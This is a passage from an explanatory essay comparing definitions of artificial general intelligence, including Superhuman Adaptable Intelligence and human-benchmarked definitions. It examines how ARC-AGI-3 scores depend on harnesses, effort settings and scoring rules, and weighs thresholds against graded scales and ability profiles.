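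Goldfeder and colleagues attribute claims that AGI has arrived to confusion about the term. They also deny that language alone is enough for intelligence. They mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, something Ruth could do easily.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI because they think humans are specialised and nothing else is general either. They propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

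Some researchers say a good definition of AGI has to be achievable, consistent and measurable. In their view, a system that does everything computable isn't achievable with finite resources, and a definition based only on human abilities can't be consistent if it counts those abilities as general. They consider OpenAI's definition unmeasurable because testers would need an ever-growing list of jobs. Measuring how fast a system learns is supposed to avoid such lists.

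But testers would still have to choose what a system should learn. Suppose a program can master any board game in a minute but can't learn anything else. Ruth needs a week to get reasonably good at a new board game, but she could also learn to drive a tram or make cheese. If the test includes only board games, the program wins easily. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the test to useful tasks, but leave others to decide whether to judge usefulness by economic value or by what society agrees on.

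They also word the definition in two ways, and whether the alien qualifies depends on the wording. If an SAI must be able to exceed humans at *any* task humans can do, the alien fails because it can't exceed humans at recognising faces. The summary of their paper requires this only for anything *important* that humans can do, so the alien would qualify if recognising faces isn't important. Ruth fails under both wordings, and so does the weak generalist, because it could never exceed humans at human tasks.

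SAI doesn't require one system to have all its skills at once. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They think a system that did both jobs would match AlphaFold only if it contained specialised parts. This is hard to test, because Goldfeder and colleagues could count any successful generalist with specialised parts as evidence for their view, and people have such parts too.

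Separate specialists would also lose the benefits of combining knowledge from different fields. Silk is made of protein, and some detergents contain enzymes that break proteins down. A mind that understood both proteins and laundry could work out that these detergents might ruin a silk shirt, but a protein program and a laundry robot that never exchanged information could not.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) also defines AGI by learning, but still uses humans as the standard. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

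### Which definitions exclude a mind more general than ours

| Definition | Ruth | Weak generalist | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | No | No | No |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median in all ten faculties | Probably not | No | Depends on the tests |
| Morris and colleagues: "competent" or better at most tasks | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI: better than humans at most valuable work | No | No | Yes |
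| Chen and colleagues: as broadly competent as an individual person | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Only if "a human" means a typical person | No | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: SAI | No | No | Only if faces aren't important |

The alien is more general than any human by almost any reasonable weighting of tasks, but a single inability excludes it, or could exclude it, under three of these definitions. Burnell and colleagues' comparison might exclude it too. The weak generalist can learn more kinds of task than we can, but of these definitions only Chen and colleagues' admits it. Wang and Goertzel's 2007 definition, which doesn't mention humans, might also admit it.

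The best reason for keeping the human standard is that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have. Researchers can test a thousand adults and find the median. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also credits Hendrycks and colleagues' approach with a precise comparison group and a century of work on designing tests. To know whether machines can take over people's work, we also need to compare them with people.

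The human standard can show that a mind is general, because a mind that could really do everything an educated adult can would be general by any ordinary meaning of the word. Failing the standard doesn't show that a mind isn't general, since it may fail for reasons as minor as the alien's. A machine's pass also calls for some caution. Psychologists choose test questions partly because the answers predict what else a person can do, and they may not predict the same things about a language model.

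### Where the system ends and its tools begin

A definition also has to specify what is being tested. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, shows how much this can matter. The games come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by making moves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

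The score depends on how many moves a player uses. Under the rules at launch, the score for each level was

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

- h is the number of moves made by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time.
- a is the number of moves the AI made.

An AI that needed twice as many moves as this person would get 25%, and one that needed ten times as many would get 1%. Ruth would also get only 25% if she solved every level with twice as many moves.

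A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it got long.

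| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two scores that most reports compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At high effort, the gap is 45 points. More effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the other, perhaps because a model that loses its reasoning after each move must redo much of it.

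The harness explains only part of Astra's score, contrary to Constantin's (2026) *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, because an earlier OpenAI model did much worse with similar help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning and condensed the record. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that, with this help, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's title describes a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games.

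The Standard harness is a little like asking Ruth to play with severe amnesia and a notebook. We usually count memory as part of a person's mind, so the Provider Adapter may be a better test of whether a system can do what a person does. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all the same way.

A harness can also give a model too much help. Researchers working with Duke University found that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness they had built by hand, scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The strategies in the harness came from the people who wrote it. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would rule out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report them and the cost.

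Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, with its built-in tools, and let the people in the comparison group use the same tools. They admit that, oddly, the same model would then count as more intelligent when someone improved the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Later results show the same problem. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. If 90% were the threshold for AGI, two of these systems would pass with an adapter, but none would pass with the Standard harness.

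### Why a perfect score might not be AGI

ARC Prize reported Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 without calling it AGI. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, while ARC-AGI-3 tests players on a particular kind of game. Someone who learned a hundred of these games quickly might still be slow to learn plumbing.

Efficiency also depends on what we count, because a system can use fewer moves than a person but cost much more. ARC Prize says Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. But the score doesn't count how much a player thinks between moves, and the test runs in the table cost about $17,000 to $48,000 each.

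Companies can also prepare their models for a type of puzzle. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous best. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this score with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and scored worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, although the test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

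Defining AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work would require different evidence. An EconoTimes article from October 2026 points out that neither score shows whether Astra does this. OpenAI has a test of professional tasks, GDPval, but reported no result for Astra.

Faisal writes that ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. If AGI were defined as passing the newest version, a system could lose that status without changing.

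### Thresholds, profiles and graded scales

A threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, which is useful when a decision depends on it, but it leaves out nearly everything the testers learned. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the alien, GPT-4 and a pocket calculator are all "not AGI", despite their very different abilities.

A graded scale captures more of the differences. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the alien could rate as "superhuman", while Ruth and the weak generalist would both rate as "emerging" at best. But these levels measure performance, so they don't show that the weak generalist can learn more kinds of task than Ruth. The alien's rating also wouldn't show its weakness with faces.

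A profile would show the alien's weakness if it included a test for it, but it could still miss the alien's strengths. Burnell and colleagues' profile has no place yet for sciences that humans can't follow, so testers would have to add a section for abilities outside the human range. They would also have to report what a mind can do now separately from what it can learn, or the weak generalist would just look like a poor student.

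Any single score for a profile of abilities depends on how we combine its parts. GPT-5's 57% is the average of its scores on the ten abilities, each as a percentage of the maximum. An average lets strength in mathematics make up for an inability to store memories. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get 0%, because its score for storing memories is zero. If it earned one of the ten points for storing memories, its average would rise to 58%, while the other figure would rise from 0% to 49%. Saying that the model can now remember a few things describes the improvement better than either change in score.

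People who need a threshold could set one for their own purpose, using only the relevant parts of the profile. For example, an airport that wanted someone to check passports against faces would have to choose Ruth over the alien, but a university that wanted help with an unsolved physics problem would choose the alien.
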